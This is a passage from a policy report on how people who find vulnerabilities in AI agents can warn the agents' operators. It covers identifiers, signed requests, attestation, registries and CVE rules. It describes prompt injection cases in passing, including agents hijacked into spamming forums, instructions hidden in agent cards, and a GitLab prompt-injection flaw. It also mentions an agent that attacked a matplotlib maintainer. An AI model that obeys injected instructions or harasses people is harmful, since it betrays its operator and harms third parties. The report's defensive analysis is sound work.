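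This argument is strong for direct customers, but it doesn't fit every arrangement. On Bedrock, Anthropic trains the model but AWS has the contact details. Changing a model is also only a partial remedy. Piao and colleagues report that OpenAI told researchers in its bounty policy that model security issues are not flaws it can fix directly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a complete defence against prompt injection may be impossible.

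But the operator chose the agent's tools and permissions. The same model can do far less damage in an agent that can only read public pages than in one with access to a company's servers. The provider may see a tool's name and description without knowing what the operator's credentials give access to. AWS makes customers responsible for what they send to a model and what it generates.

Opponents also worry about surveillance, and a 2026 dispute shows why. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The security research firm Securosis objected that Bedrock had lost its neutrality. Anthropic gives a serious reason for keeping the data: some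 attacks become visible only across many requests. AWS now says that it doesn't share this content with providers and does any required review itself. But it still keeps the content for up to 30 days, so the change mostly settled who could read the data, and the question of whether anyone should have it largely remains.

A provider can relay a warning to an operator with a working email address, even if the name on the account is false. But a law that punished providers for failing to reach an operator would give them a reason to demand identity documents from everyone. People who use a pseudonym for protection would lose that protection, and operators who are hiding on purpose could still avoid the provider by downloading a model.

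Much of this disagreement disappears if the duty is narrow. A provider could be required to forward a credible report when its existing records match an account, but not to keep more data or check anyone's identity. That seems reasonable for a company that already emails customers about its own concerns. Justifying a requirement to keep logs so that more searches succeed would take much better evidence that relayed warnings lead to repairs. In the 2016 experiment with web hosts, warnings about old versions of WordPress raised the repair rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

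## Would agent identifiers and attestation lead a finder to the operator?

A model provider can relay a warning only if the finder knows which provider to ask. If the agent's messages carried an agent identifier, a label that others can use to look up information about the agent, the finder wouldn't have to guess. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several kinds of identifier since 2024, mostly to help websites decide which agents to let in or to help investigators find someone to hold responsible. Few were designed with security warnings in mind, so the contact details a finder needs are often optional or missing.

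A related technique, attestation, produces signed evidence of a system's software, model or hardware. It could show which agents an advisory applies to, though someone would still have to know where to send the warning.

### Three proposals for identifying agents

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the lead author of three early proposals. One of them, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024), suggests attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as a header on a request to a website or a watermark in an image. The identifier might show only that an AI agent was involved, or it might single out one agent and link to an agent card. The card could describe the agent's underlying model, software, tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind the agent, including the user.

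The company that runs the agent as a service (the deployer) would attach the identifier, since everything the agent sends already passes through its systems. Who could read the identifier would depend on the setting; for a bank transfer, it might be the bank, the other party or both. In the paper's example of incident response, a regulator receives complaints about an agent running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to an agent card, then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

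A finder could report a vulnerability in the same way, but only with access to the card. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing user-identifying records only when someone shows a compelling need or a third party approves. A regulator investigating fraud would probably qualify, but a stranger with a bug report might not.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, June 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and any useful information about the instance. For a basic version, the paper suggests that deployers link to a document describing the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

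One scenario in the paper resembles a vulnerability warning. An agent falls victim to a prompt injection, or malfunctions, and starts spamming discussion forums. It has given each forum its ID, so the forums can block it and report it to the deployer. The deployer receives several reports about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down and notify the user. The forums never need the user's name. But the paper acknowledges that a deployer might not respond.

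An ID for each session would help a company that runs millions of agents, because a report would identify the one with the problem. It would work less well for an agent that runs for months. If the agent started a new session every morning, its ID would change daily, and the deployer could trace an old ID only if it had kept a record of it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025) deals more directly with the person behind the agent. It describes identity binding, which means checking the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. The name needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal or use it when necessary, much as internet providers can share customers' details in a criminal investigation. The paper leaves open who could ask for a name, and whether having an agent's ID should entitle someone to contact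 the agent.

All three proposals work best when a company runs the agent for its users. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, used OpenClaw, so there was no company running the agent that could issue an ID. Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the practical details for self-run agents to future work, but suggests a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates.

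### How a signed request works

An identifier that anyone can copy may lead the finder to the wrong person. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is trying to solve this with digital signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, give the current draft of the method:

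1. Whoever is responsible for the agent creates two matching keys. The agent's software uses the private key to sign requests, and anyone can use the public key to check them. The public key goes on a web page.
2. When the agent asks a website for something, its software signs part of the request. It adds the signature, a list of what the signature covers, the times when it starts and expires, and the address of the page with the public key.
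3. The website fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The website checks the signature. If it is valid, someone holding a key published at that address signed the request.

The identifier is a web address, so it stays the same when the key changes. The address may lead to a company or to a page that somebody set up yesterday. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and it also doesn't show whether the agent is harmless.

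For a commercial agent, the provider would usually sign. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT Agent, so the signature leads to OpenAI, not to the person using the agent. That is enough for a warning if OpenAI is willing to pass it on. If someone runs an agent alone, the address would have to be one that they or a helper had set up.

If the coding agent that posted its own credentials had signed its requests, the code-hosting site would have received the signature. The researcher reading the agent's public reply would not have seen it, because the signature is in the request's headers, not in the comment. The researcher would have learned the agent's web address only if the site displayed it next to the account name or looked it up when asked, and the draft doesn't require the site to do either.

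Coding agents also often post through an API, an interface meant for programs. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers only websites meant for people and excludes APIs. A code-hosting site could still accept signatures on its API, but the group isn't writing a standard for that.

### The contact on the card

A signed request contains a web address but no contact details. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a Signature Agent Card, a file in which an agent's owner describes the agent. The card can give a name, a web page about the agent, the purpose of its visits, how many requests to expect and a list of contacts. The sample card has an email address for "bot-support".

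The contacts field is optional, and the draft has no separate field for security reports. A support mailbox may be fine for complaints about an agent that sends too many requests, but whoever reads it might not recognise a vulnerability report or keep it secret. If the identifier is on the operator's own domain, the finder can also look there for a security.txt file, which is meant to say where to report vulnerabilities.

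The group could still add a security field, because neither document is final. The IETF approved the charter in October 2025 and expected finished specifications for both signing and additional information by the end of April 2026. The signing method was still a draft in September, and the June version of the card had "TODO" in place of most of its privacy section.

The group is also considering a scheme that would reveal much less. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes an organisation, called an anchor, that checks whether an agent's owner meets certain conditions, such as being a registered company. The agent can then prove to a website that the anchor approved it without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is. The IETF's July meeting agenda (2026) gave this proposal 40 minutes, the same as signed requests.

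Anonymous credentials would make a targeted warning very difficult, because the website couldn't link two visits by the same agent and the anchor couldn't work out which customer had made a particular visit. The anchor might still have an email address for everyone it had approved. It could then privately ask all of them whether a certain account was theirs, whereas the matplotlib maintainer asked everyone running OpenClaw publicly.

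### Credentials that name the user

Signed requests identify an agent by its web address, whereas a delegation credential also identifies the person who authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The scheme uses three signed digital tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one records what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long.

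A bank that received these tokens could check that a customer had sent the agent. It would probably also know whom to contact if the agent turned out to be vulnerable, since tokens that identify users often include an email address. A finder outside the bank would not see the tokens and would have to ask the bank to forward the warning. The scheme therefore helps most with services where the user already has an account, and those services usually have the user's email address anyway.

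The US standards agency, NIST, is working on similar methods for agents inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration project that would link agents to the employees who use them and record what each agent does. For now, the project excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", which is how a website would probably classify the pseudonymous coding agent.

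The project could still help with the last step of a warning. If a finder traces an agent to a large company, the company's security team has to find out which employee set it up, and good internal records would show this. Booth and colleagues asked the public what information an agent's identity should include, so respondents could suggest a security contact. They received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for November whose description still called the project "planned". NIST has meanwhile begun a series of blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

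| Proposal | Whom or what it identifies | Where a security report could go |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The deployer, and possibly the user, developers and agent software | The deployer |
| ID for one instance | One session, with the deployer's name as an option | The deployer, which could notify the user |
| Identity binding | A person or company, perhaps known only to an intermediary | The intermediary, if it agreed to forward reports |
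| Signed web request | A web address and a key | Nowhere, unless the address leads to a contact |
| Signature Agent Card | Whatever name the agent's owner chooses | An optional general contact |
| Anonymous credential | The anchor that approved the agent | The anchor, which couldn't tell whose agent it was |
| Delegation credential | The user and the agent | The service that received the credential |
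| NIST's planned project | Agents and users inside a company | The company, if the finder knows which one it is |

Only the agent card would likely name the maker of the agent software. If the flaw is in the software itself, most of these identifiers would lead the finder to someone who can install a patch but not write one.

### Stolen keys and false contacts

An attacker can pose as a company's web crawler by copying the crawler's label. Copying a signed agent's web address wouldn't work, because the website the attacker visits would fetch the public key from that address and find that the attacker's signature didn't match.

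An attacker who steals the private key can sign as the agent until websites stop accepting the key. The draft from Meunier and Major has no way to revoke a key immediately. The owner can only remove it from the web page that lists it and wait for websites to fetch the page again. Their sample page lets websites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a website that fetched the page just before the owner removed a stolen key could accept the thief's signatures for almost another day. Digital tokens that prove identity and grant access can also be stolen, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting them in September.

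To intercept warnings, an attacker who stole the key would also have to take over the web page that lists the contact details, since the key doesn't control that page. This is a good reason to keep an agent's contact details somewhere the agent can't edit.

But an attacker may not need to steal anything. If a prompt injection causes an agent to post malicious code, the agent's software will sign that request like any other, and the signature will be valid. The identifier would still lead to the right operator, which is what the finder needs, but somebody might treat the signature as proof that the operator meant to post the code. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against innocent users, and say an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation.

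A dishonest operator could also put someone else's email address on the card. That person would then receive complaints about an unfamiliar agent and details of its unrepaired flaw. The finder should hold back the details until a reply includes proof of control, such as a random phrase chosen by the finder and signed with the agent's private key. This is a neater version of the exchange of keys that the matplotlib maintainer devised, although a thief who had the private key could also pass the test.

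### Who else can look up an agent?

If a finder can use an identifier to learn about an agent, so can an attacker. Chan and colleagues point out that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers pick valuable targets. An attacker who knew which websites an agent often visited could plant prompt injections there.

Internet scans already give attackers lists of exposed control panels. Identifiers could add agents that no scan can find, such as one on a laptop that accepts no outside connections but visits hundreds of websites a day. Each of those websites would have a record of the agent's web address. If a public card also gave the agent's software version, an attacker could search the cards for a version with a known flaw.

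The Signature Agent Card has no field for the software version. This makes it harder for a finder to tell whether an advisory applies to an agent, but it is probably the right choice for a public page. A finder who has a contact for the operator can ask which version the agent runs.

Limiting who can read a card would reduce the risk further, but it would also keep out honest finders who are strangers to the operator, because no one can list every finder in advance. The simplest division is to publish the contact and let the operator decide who sees the version, tools and permissions.

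Permanent identifiers also let websites combine their records of an agent, which reveals a lot about a person whose agent shops, books travel and answers email for them. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular human and suggest naming a role or company instead. A firm with thousands of customers behind one key can do this easily, but a role name gives little protection to a hobbyist with a single agent, because every request signed with that key comes from the same person's agent.

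### Contacts that don't reveal a name

Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that linking agents to legal identities could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. But a finder can warn an operator without knowing their name, as long as the finder has an address that the operator reads.

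The simplest solution is a pseudonymous mailbox. An operator could open an email account under the agent's name, put the address on the card and forward messages to their own inbox. The finder would learn nothing else about the operator. The operator would have to keep the agent out of that mailbox. Mailboxes also fall out of use, and a finder who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone has seen the message.

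A card could also include a second public key for encrypting messages. The finder could then post an encrypted report in a public place, such as the agent's project page, and only the holder of the matching private key could read it. This would work even if the email address no longer did. But the operator would need to know the message was there and keep the private key where the agent couldn't use it, and most hobbyists wouldn't bother to do all that.

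Identity escrow goes further by having an intermediary check the operator's legal identity, keep it secret and reveal it only under agreed conditions. People harmed by an agent might need this to take the operator to court. But the intermediary then holds a database of names that hackers could steal or a government could demand. An intermediary that only forwards warnings could manage with a working email address, so collecting passports for that purpose would be excessive.

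The two services could be separate. An operator might give a relay an email address for warnings, and give an escrow service a legal name only when the agent does something with serious consequences, such as moving large sums of money. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest concentrating ID requirements on services such as large financial transactions and contacting people, and they would still let agents without IDs use services.

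### How attestation works

An identifier might help a finder reach an operator, but it doesn't show whether the operator's agent has a particular flaw. Attestation can help when the flaw is in a known version of the software. It usually has three steps:

1. **Measurement.** Before the agent starts, a trusted part of the machine computes a hash of the program's files, which changes if anyone alters the program.
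2. **Signature.** A security chip, or a protected area of the processor, signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. It also signs a random number that the checker has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old answer. A cloud company or software vendor can sign instead, but then the checker has to trust that company.
3. **Verification.** The checker confirms that the signature is genuine and compares the hash with those the software's maker has published for its releases.

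Suppose a hosting company has 1,000 customers who run the same agent software on machines that support attestation. The software's maker announces that version 4.1 has a serious flaw and that version 4.2 fixes it, and publishes the hash of each version. The host requests a new attestation from all 1,000 machines. Of these, 640 match version 4.2, 240 match version 4.1, and 120 match no official release.

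The host can now email the 240 customers who need to update and leave the 640 alone. The other 120 may have edited the program or installed a fork, and their versions might still contain the flaw, so they should get a more cautious message. A week later, the host can repeat the check and see how many of the 240 have updated. Nobody could do this for Flowise, because scans counted exposed copies without showing how many were out of date.

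In this example, the host gets the contact details from its customer records. If a website's owner received the same attestations, they would know which visiting agents were vulnerable but would still need an identifier or an account to reach the operators. An attacker who received the attestations would have a list of targets, so machines should send attestations only to a checker that the operator trusts.

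Agent software can check its own version and warn its operator without attestation. Attestation is worth the extra trouble when someone other than the operator needs to check the version and can't trust the software's own report because an attacker may have altered the software.

### What attestation can't show

In the example, the 640 agents on version 4.2 are free of one flaw, but they may still follow instructions hidden in a web page. A prompt injection arrives as text after the measurement and doesn't change the program, so the attestation wouldn't reveal it. The pseudonymous coding agent could have produced a valid attestation just before it posted its credentials.

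The operator's instructions cause a different problem. They are usually in a settings file or the agent's memory, along with the permissions that determine how much damage an attack can do. If the measurement leaves out the instructions, two agents with the same hash may behave completely differently. Including them gives almost every agent a unique hash that matches nothing on the maker's list. The checker could ask to read the instructions, but Chan and colleagues note that these can contain sensitive information about the user.

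Attestation by the operator's machine also can't cover a hosted model. The machine can attest to the program that sends requests to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the model runs on the provider's computers. The provider can update the model and change the agent's behaviour while the attestation stays the same. To cover the model, the provider would have to attest to its own servers and link that evidence to each answer. An agent that runs on downloaded weights is easier to check, because the machine can measure the weights along with the program.

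Operators with physical access to their own machines may be able to extract the signing key from the hardware and forge attestations. A careless operator has no reason to do this, so forgery is a minor problem when a finder is trying to warn the operator. It matters more when a website uses attestation to decide which agents to trust.

Someone could go beyond attestation and certify that an agent behaves safely, but such certificates have a poor record elsewhere. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices and often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with TrustARC's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Untrustworthy websites had more reason to want the certificate, and the same could happen with agents.

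### Will the right operators sign up?

The operators who most need a warning are those who left a control panel open, forgot the agent was running or never installed an update. They are also the least likely to create a key pair, publish a card and keep a contact address up to date. Staufer and colleagues found that even commercial agents rarely signed their requests.

Better defaults could help with carelessness. *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, mentions free reference code in two programming languages for signing, so the maker of a program like OpenClaw could build signing into the installation. The set-up program could create the keys and ask for an email address for security warnings. Publishing the key would be harder, because many people who run an agent on a laptop have no website to put it on.

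The maker could host a page for each installation on its own site. Finders would write to the maker, which could forward the message without revealing the operator's address. But the maker would have to run a contact service for everyone who installs its free software, and many of those users chose to run it themselves to avoid depending on a company. A single page for all installations would protect privacy better, but it wouldn't show which operator to warn.

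Operators who hide on purpose can avoid all of this by leaving requests unsigned or creating a new web address whenever the old one attracts complaints. Meunier and Major say their method is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. They add that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intentions or grounds for a website to treat the request differently.

Websites could require identifiers, which Chan and colleagues discuss as a way to reach agents that people run themselves. They warn that if useful services accepted only agents from approved companies, people would come under strong pressure to use those companies, whatever their privacy practices. As a milder incentive, they suggest that courts or regulators could consider the use of identifiers when deciding an operator's liability. This would be a weak incentive for an operator who expects never to be found.

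On a site with user accounts, a compulsory identifier might not add much. GitHub already asks for an email address, so it could forward a warning about an agent's account without any new standard. Identifiers would be more useful for agents that visit websites without logging in, because an IP address may be the website's only clue to the operator.

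## Would a registry of agents close the gap?

An agent identifier helps the finder of a flaw only if someone keeps a record of whom it belongs to. A registry is a directory of such records. Several exist, mostly to help agents find tools or each other, so few collect a security contact. The agents hardest to trace are also likely to be missing from any voluntary list. A fair test of each design is therefore whether someone who finds a flaw in an unregistered, self-hosted agent could reach anyone.

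### Directories of tools and agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, has an official registry that lists tool servers, not the agents that use them. According to MCP's documentation, a publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or a domain before listing a server under that name. The registry excludes private servers and leaves scanning code for flaws to others. MCP's *Moderation policy* limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a server with an unrepaired flaw can stay listed.

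Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). Of these, 17,190 named a code repository on GitHub, but 2,548 of the links were dead. That leaves about 68 per cent of entries with a project page where someone who finds a vulnerability could try to report it.

A project page does not always offer a private way to report a vulnerability. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers open to the internet and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Most of the developers were individuals, and many had no security contact. Padilla mostly used GitHub's private advisory system, and opened an issue in the project's repository when private reporting was unavailable. Some developers fixed the problem within a day, while others had abandoned their projects but left the servers running. Of 464 servers that Padilla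 confirmed on 21 July, 193 had stopped responding three days later, so a directory of running servers would quickly go out of date.

The MCP registry only partly passes the test. If the flaw is in a listed tool that an unregistered agent uses, the finder may be able to reach the tool's maintainer. But neither the maintainer nor the registry has a list of the people who installed it. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol provides no way to notify existing users of such a move.

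Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025, describes the agents themselves. A publisher puts an agent card, a file listing what the agent can do and how to connect to it, at a fixed address on its own domain. The card can name the agent's provider, but Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page lists only an organisation's name and a web address for this entry. The protocol has no central list of cards. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million domains that found 310 cards. The paper's main concern is that attackers can hide instructions in a card. Such instructions could hijack an AI agent that a finder sends to look up contacts.

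### Names modelled on internet domains

*AgentHub* (2025) describes the Agent Name Service (ANS) as a directory for agents in the style of DNS, the internet's domain name system. In the original proposal, a registration authority checks each applicant, and the agent receives a certificate that ties its name to a key. Other agents can then look up the name and get a signed record of where to connect.

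*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five registry designs, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a managed directory for a company's own agents. Like the records in NIST's planned project, Entra Agent ID would help only after a finder had reached the company.

People register domain names because visitors couldn't find their websites otherwise. Someone whose agent offers services to other agents has a similar reason to register it. But MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, went to other people's projects and nobody needed to look it up, so its operator would have lost nothing by staying out of ANS. The same is true of most agents that people run for themselves.

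### What happened to domain owners' records

For years, anyone could look up a domain in WHOIS and usually find the owner's name, postal address, phone number and email address. Researchers used these records to warn owners about flaws. Spammers also harvested the records, and some owners gave false details or paid a company to be listed in their place.

About a week before the EU's data protection regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, adopted temporary rules that let registrars hide most personal details. Many registrars also hid the details of customers outside Europe because it was simpler to treat everyone alike.

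Under these rules, a registrar that hides an owner's email address must provide a web form or a substitute address that forwards messages. Someone who needs to know the owner's identity, such as a lawyer or a police officer, can ask the registrar to disclose it. ICANN launched a central service for these requests in November 2023, but the registrar still decides whether to hand over the name.

Someone who finds a vulnerability only needs their warning forwarded, but relayed contacts are harder to use than public ones. A researcher can email 5,000 addresses in an afternoon, while 5,000 web forms may each require solving a puzzle to prove the sender is human.

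An agent registry would also have to choose between publishing operators' contact details and relaying messages to them. Public contacts suit companies, which can set up a mailbox for security reports. A relay is the better default for individuals because a published address exposes them to spam and harassment. The registry would need to test each address regularly, confirm to finders that their reports were delivered, and let established senders such as the Shadowserver Foundation submit warnings in bulk.

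Domain registrars can also make owners keep their details current. They must verify a new owner's email address or phone number, and if the owner doesn't respond, they have to check the details by hand or suspend the domain. Suspension is a serious threat because it takes the website offline, but an agent registry couldn't do anything comparable to an agent on somebody's laptop.

### Blockchain records

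ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public databases that no single company controls. It went live on 29 January 2026. Anyone who pays a transaction fee can register an agent and receive a token that represents it. They can then link the token to a file describing the agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification does not require contact details in this file, although an operator can include an email address, according to Datawallet's *ERC-8004 Explained*.

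A later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports 386,665 on 26 networks, apparently from earlier that year.

Few of these entries seem to describe a working agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three major blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3 per cent of entries on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. Across all three, that was roughly 12,000 of 173,473 entries, or 7 per cent. More than half of the Ethereum entries linked to no file.

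The entries can also be false. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, about an early draft, a participant noted that someone could register an agent under someone else's domain and the blockchain program could not detect this.

An ERC-8004 entry does give someone who finds a vulnerability in a registered agent a way to try to contact its owner. Every token belongs to a blockchain address, and anyone can send that address a transaction with a short message attached, without knowing who owns it. The message is public and permanent, so the finder would have to encrypt it or leave out the details. The owner may also never check for messages. Some addresses belong to programs rather than people. Xiong and colleagues found that a project called UniAgent keeps 1,243 tokens in a shared program, where a message might reach nobody.

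### Registries required by governments

The trade publication Forkast reports that China requires companies to register generative AI services offered to the public, and that its approval process treats agents as such services. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert classes the law as a registration requirement for businesses (*Law on Artificial Intelligence including registration requirement enters into force*).

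The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems that will include their providers' contact details. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that an agent isn't necessarily high-risk under the Act. They also note that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) summarizes a draft US bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, keep a registry of trusted agents. The bill would also guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms. The summary doesn't mention a security contact or say whether platforms would have to turn away unregistered agents.

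All these schemes are aimed mainly at businesses that supply AI to other people. A hobbyist who runs a coding agent for their own use would probably not have to register under any of them.

| Registry | What it lists | Who checks the entry | Is a working security contact required? | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Public tool servers | The registry checks who controls the name | No | 21,643 in August 2026 |
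| A2A agent cards | Agents that work for other agents | Nobody centrally | No | 310 found on 36.1 million domains |
| Agent Name Service | Agents' names and addresses | A registration authority, under the proposal | Apparently not | Unknown |
| ERC-8004 | Tokens that represent agents | Nobody | No | 530,266 by 1 September 2026 |
| EU database | High-risk AI systems | The provider enters the details | Contact details, but not specifically for security | High-risk rules not yet in force |
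| Draft US registry | Trusted consumer agents | The Federal Trade Commission | Not mentioned in the summary | None, as it is only a proposal |

If someone finds a flaw in an unregistered, self-hosted agent, these would only help them reach the maintainer of a listed tool. A registry can do more only if fewer agents are unregistered, which means somebody has to make operators join.

### Why cars and drones are easier to register

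Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a legal identity with linking a car to its driver through a licence plate. Car registration is an attractive model because it is already used to warn owners about flaws. When a manufacturer recalls a car in the United States, it uses state registration records to find the current owners and posts them a letter, so even someone who bought the car second-hand gets the warning.

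Car registration is enforceable because cars are large and people drive them in public. A dealer often handles the paperwork at the sale, the police can see the plate, and the owner has to renew the registration. If the owner ignores the rules, the authorities can fine them or seize the car.

Drones are a closer comparison, since they are cheap and the operator may be out of sight. In the United States, people must register any recreational drone heavier than 250 grams and mark it with the registration number. Most of these drones must also broadcast an identifier and their operator's location while flying. Anyone nearby can receive the broadcast, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. Hobbyists resisted this system. A court struck down registration for recreational drones in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year.

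An agent shares few of the features that make these schemes work. Someone can copy it in seconds, and the copy doesn't need a number of its own. Its operator can delete it and start another under a new name. Registry entries multiply just as easily where registration is cheap. Xiong and colleagues found that just 446 Ethereum transactions created 15,607 registrations.

It is also unclear when a modified agent should count as a new one. A car keeps the same identification number for life, but an operator can change an agent's model, tools and instructions in an afternoon. Records can quickly become outdated. Kraishan found that 51 per cent of MCP servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or online address between versions.

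But many agents depend on things their operators can't copy, such as a rented server, a paid account with a model provider, or an account on the site where the agent works. A government could require the companies that supply these to ask for proof of registration. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a laptop needs neither the server nor the model account, so the sites the agent visits may be the only place to enforce the rule.

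### If platforms refused unregistered agents

Suppose a code-hosting site let automated accounts post only if they belonged to a registry that had tested the operator's email address. The researcher who saw the coding agent post its own credentials could enter the agent's account name in the registry's form, and the registry would forward the warning to the operator, who could keep using a pseudonym.

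The site could already do this with the email address on the account, so a registry would be more useful when a flaw affects thousands of operators. If each entry privately recorded the agent's software and version, the makers of OpenClaw could ask the registry to email everyone running an affected release, much like a car recall. The strongest argument for a registry is that these emails would reach the operators of agents on private laptops, which internet scans and hosting companies miss.

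The benefit would depend on how many operators joined and kept their details current. If 60 per cent registered and 80 per cent of their addresses still worked, a recall notice would reach 48 per cent of operators. These operators would probably be more careful than average, and so more likely to have heard about the flaw already. As with identifiers, agent software could register the operator during installation and update the registered version automatically.

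Platforms would also have to recognise agents to refuse them, and even some commercial agents look like a person using Chrome. Refusing unregistered agents would give operators a new reason to disguise theirs, and a finder who came across a disguised agent might not realise it was an agent. The rule would therefore work mainly on operators who were careless about registering.

### What registration would cost

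A hobbyist might start an agent to sort family photographs and delete it the next day. Registering it would take some effort for almost no benefit, and many people would forget to cancel the entry. Researchers sometimes start thousands of agents for one experiment, and some need to see how a website treats an agent that does not announce itself. A strict registration rule could make that work impossible on participating sites.

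A registry that recorded each operator's software version would also give anyone who broke into it a list of vulnerable operators. Storing only email addresses could reduce the damage, but then the registry couldn't send a recall only to the operators running a particular version.

Whoever ran the registry would also gain considerable power, because they could shut an operator out of every participating site by deleting one entry. Warner's office presents its bill as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies, but an approval process can also favour firms that can afford lawyers. Operators would need a quick way to appeal, and a registry meant only for warnings shouldn't judge whether an agent is trustworthy.

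A registry could limit these burdens by borrowing from drone rules, which exempt the lightest recreational drones and set aside areas where people can fly without broadcasting an identifier. It could exempt agents that only read public pages or work within their operator's own files, and websites could provide test areas for unregistered agents. Registration would apply to agents that post publicly, spend money or change other people's data. That would have included MJ Rathbun but not the agent that sorted family photographs.

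## Do flaws in model behaviour belong in the CVE list?

Unlike a registry, which would let a finder look up an operator, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list describes flaws in public and leaves operators to look them up. In principle, it can therefore warn operators whom nobody can identify. But the list best suits mistakes in particular versions of particular programs, and some of the most serious flaws in agents come from how a language model responds to text. Security experts disagree about whether those flaws should get CVE numbers.

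### What a CVE record contains

Without a CVE identifier, a finder, a software maker and a company's security team might waste days working out whether they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out what goes in each identifier's record. The record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, give the flaw's type or cause, describe it in English and link to another public page about it. It should also say which versions are vulnerable and which version fixes the problem.

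A prompt injection can fit this format well. In October 2026, the code-hosting company GitLab published CVE-2026-96893, about a flaw that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions. The agent might then run commands that appeared to come from somebody else. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists the vulnerable releases and the versions customers should upgrade to (19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or later). Administrators who know which release they run can quickly tell whether they need to upgrade.

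A CVE record can't serve as a private warning. CVE rules don't allow a record to be the first public disclosure of a flaw. If nobody is going to make the flaw public, the organisation that assigned the identifier has to withdraw it.

### What the rules count as a vulnerability

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that may assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope, such as their own products. Under the CVE rules, CNAs are supposed to look for a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A broader definition in the rules covers any behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

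The broader definition could cover much of what language models do. A model clearly violates a security policy if it shows one customer another customer's files. If it explains how to pick a lock, it may violate its provider's usage rules, but it is doubtful that those rules count as a security policy.

A CNA can't decide whether a flaw belongs in the CVE list based solely on whether the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If all the affected products exist only as hosted services, the record must include a tag to indicate this, which strongly suggests that customers have nothing to install.

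CNAs should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes an authorised user makes to them. They also should not count a bypass of an inherently imperfect defence, such as an attack-detection filter, unless the defence barely works or has a specific flaw of its own.

This leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a dispute in which one CNA initially didn't consider an issue a vulnerability and another eventually published a record for it. Under the rules, a CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should lean towards assigning a number.

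### Unsafe file loading, EchoLeak and a jailbreak

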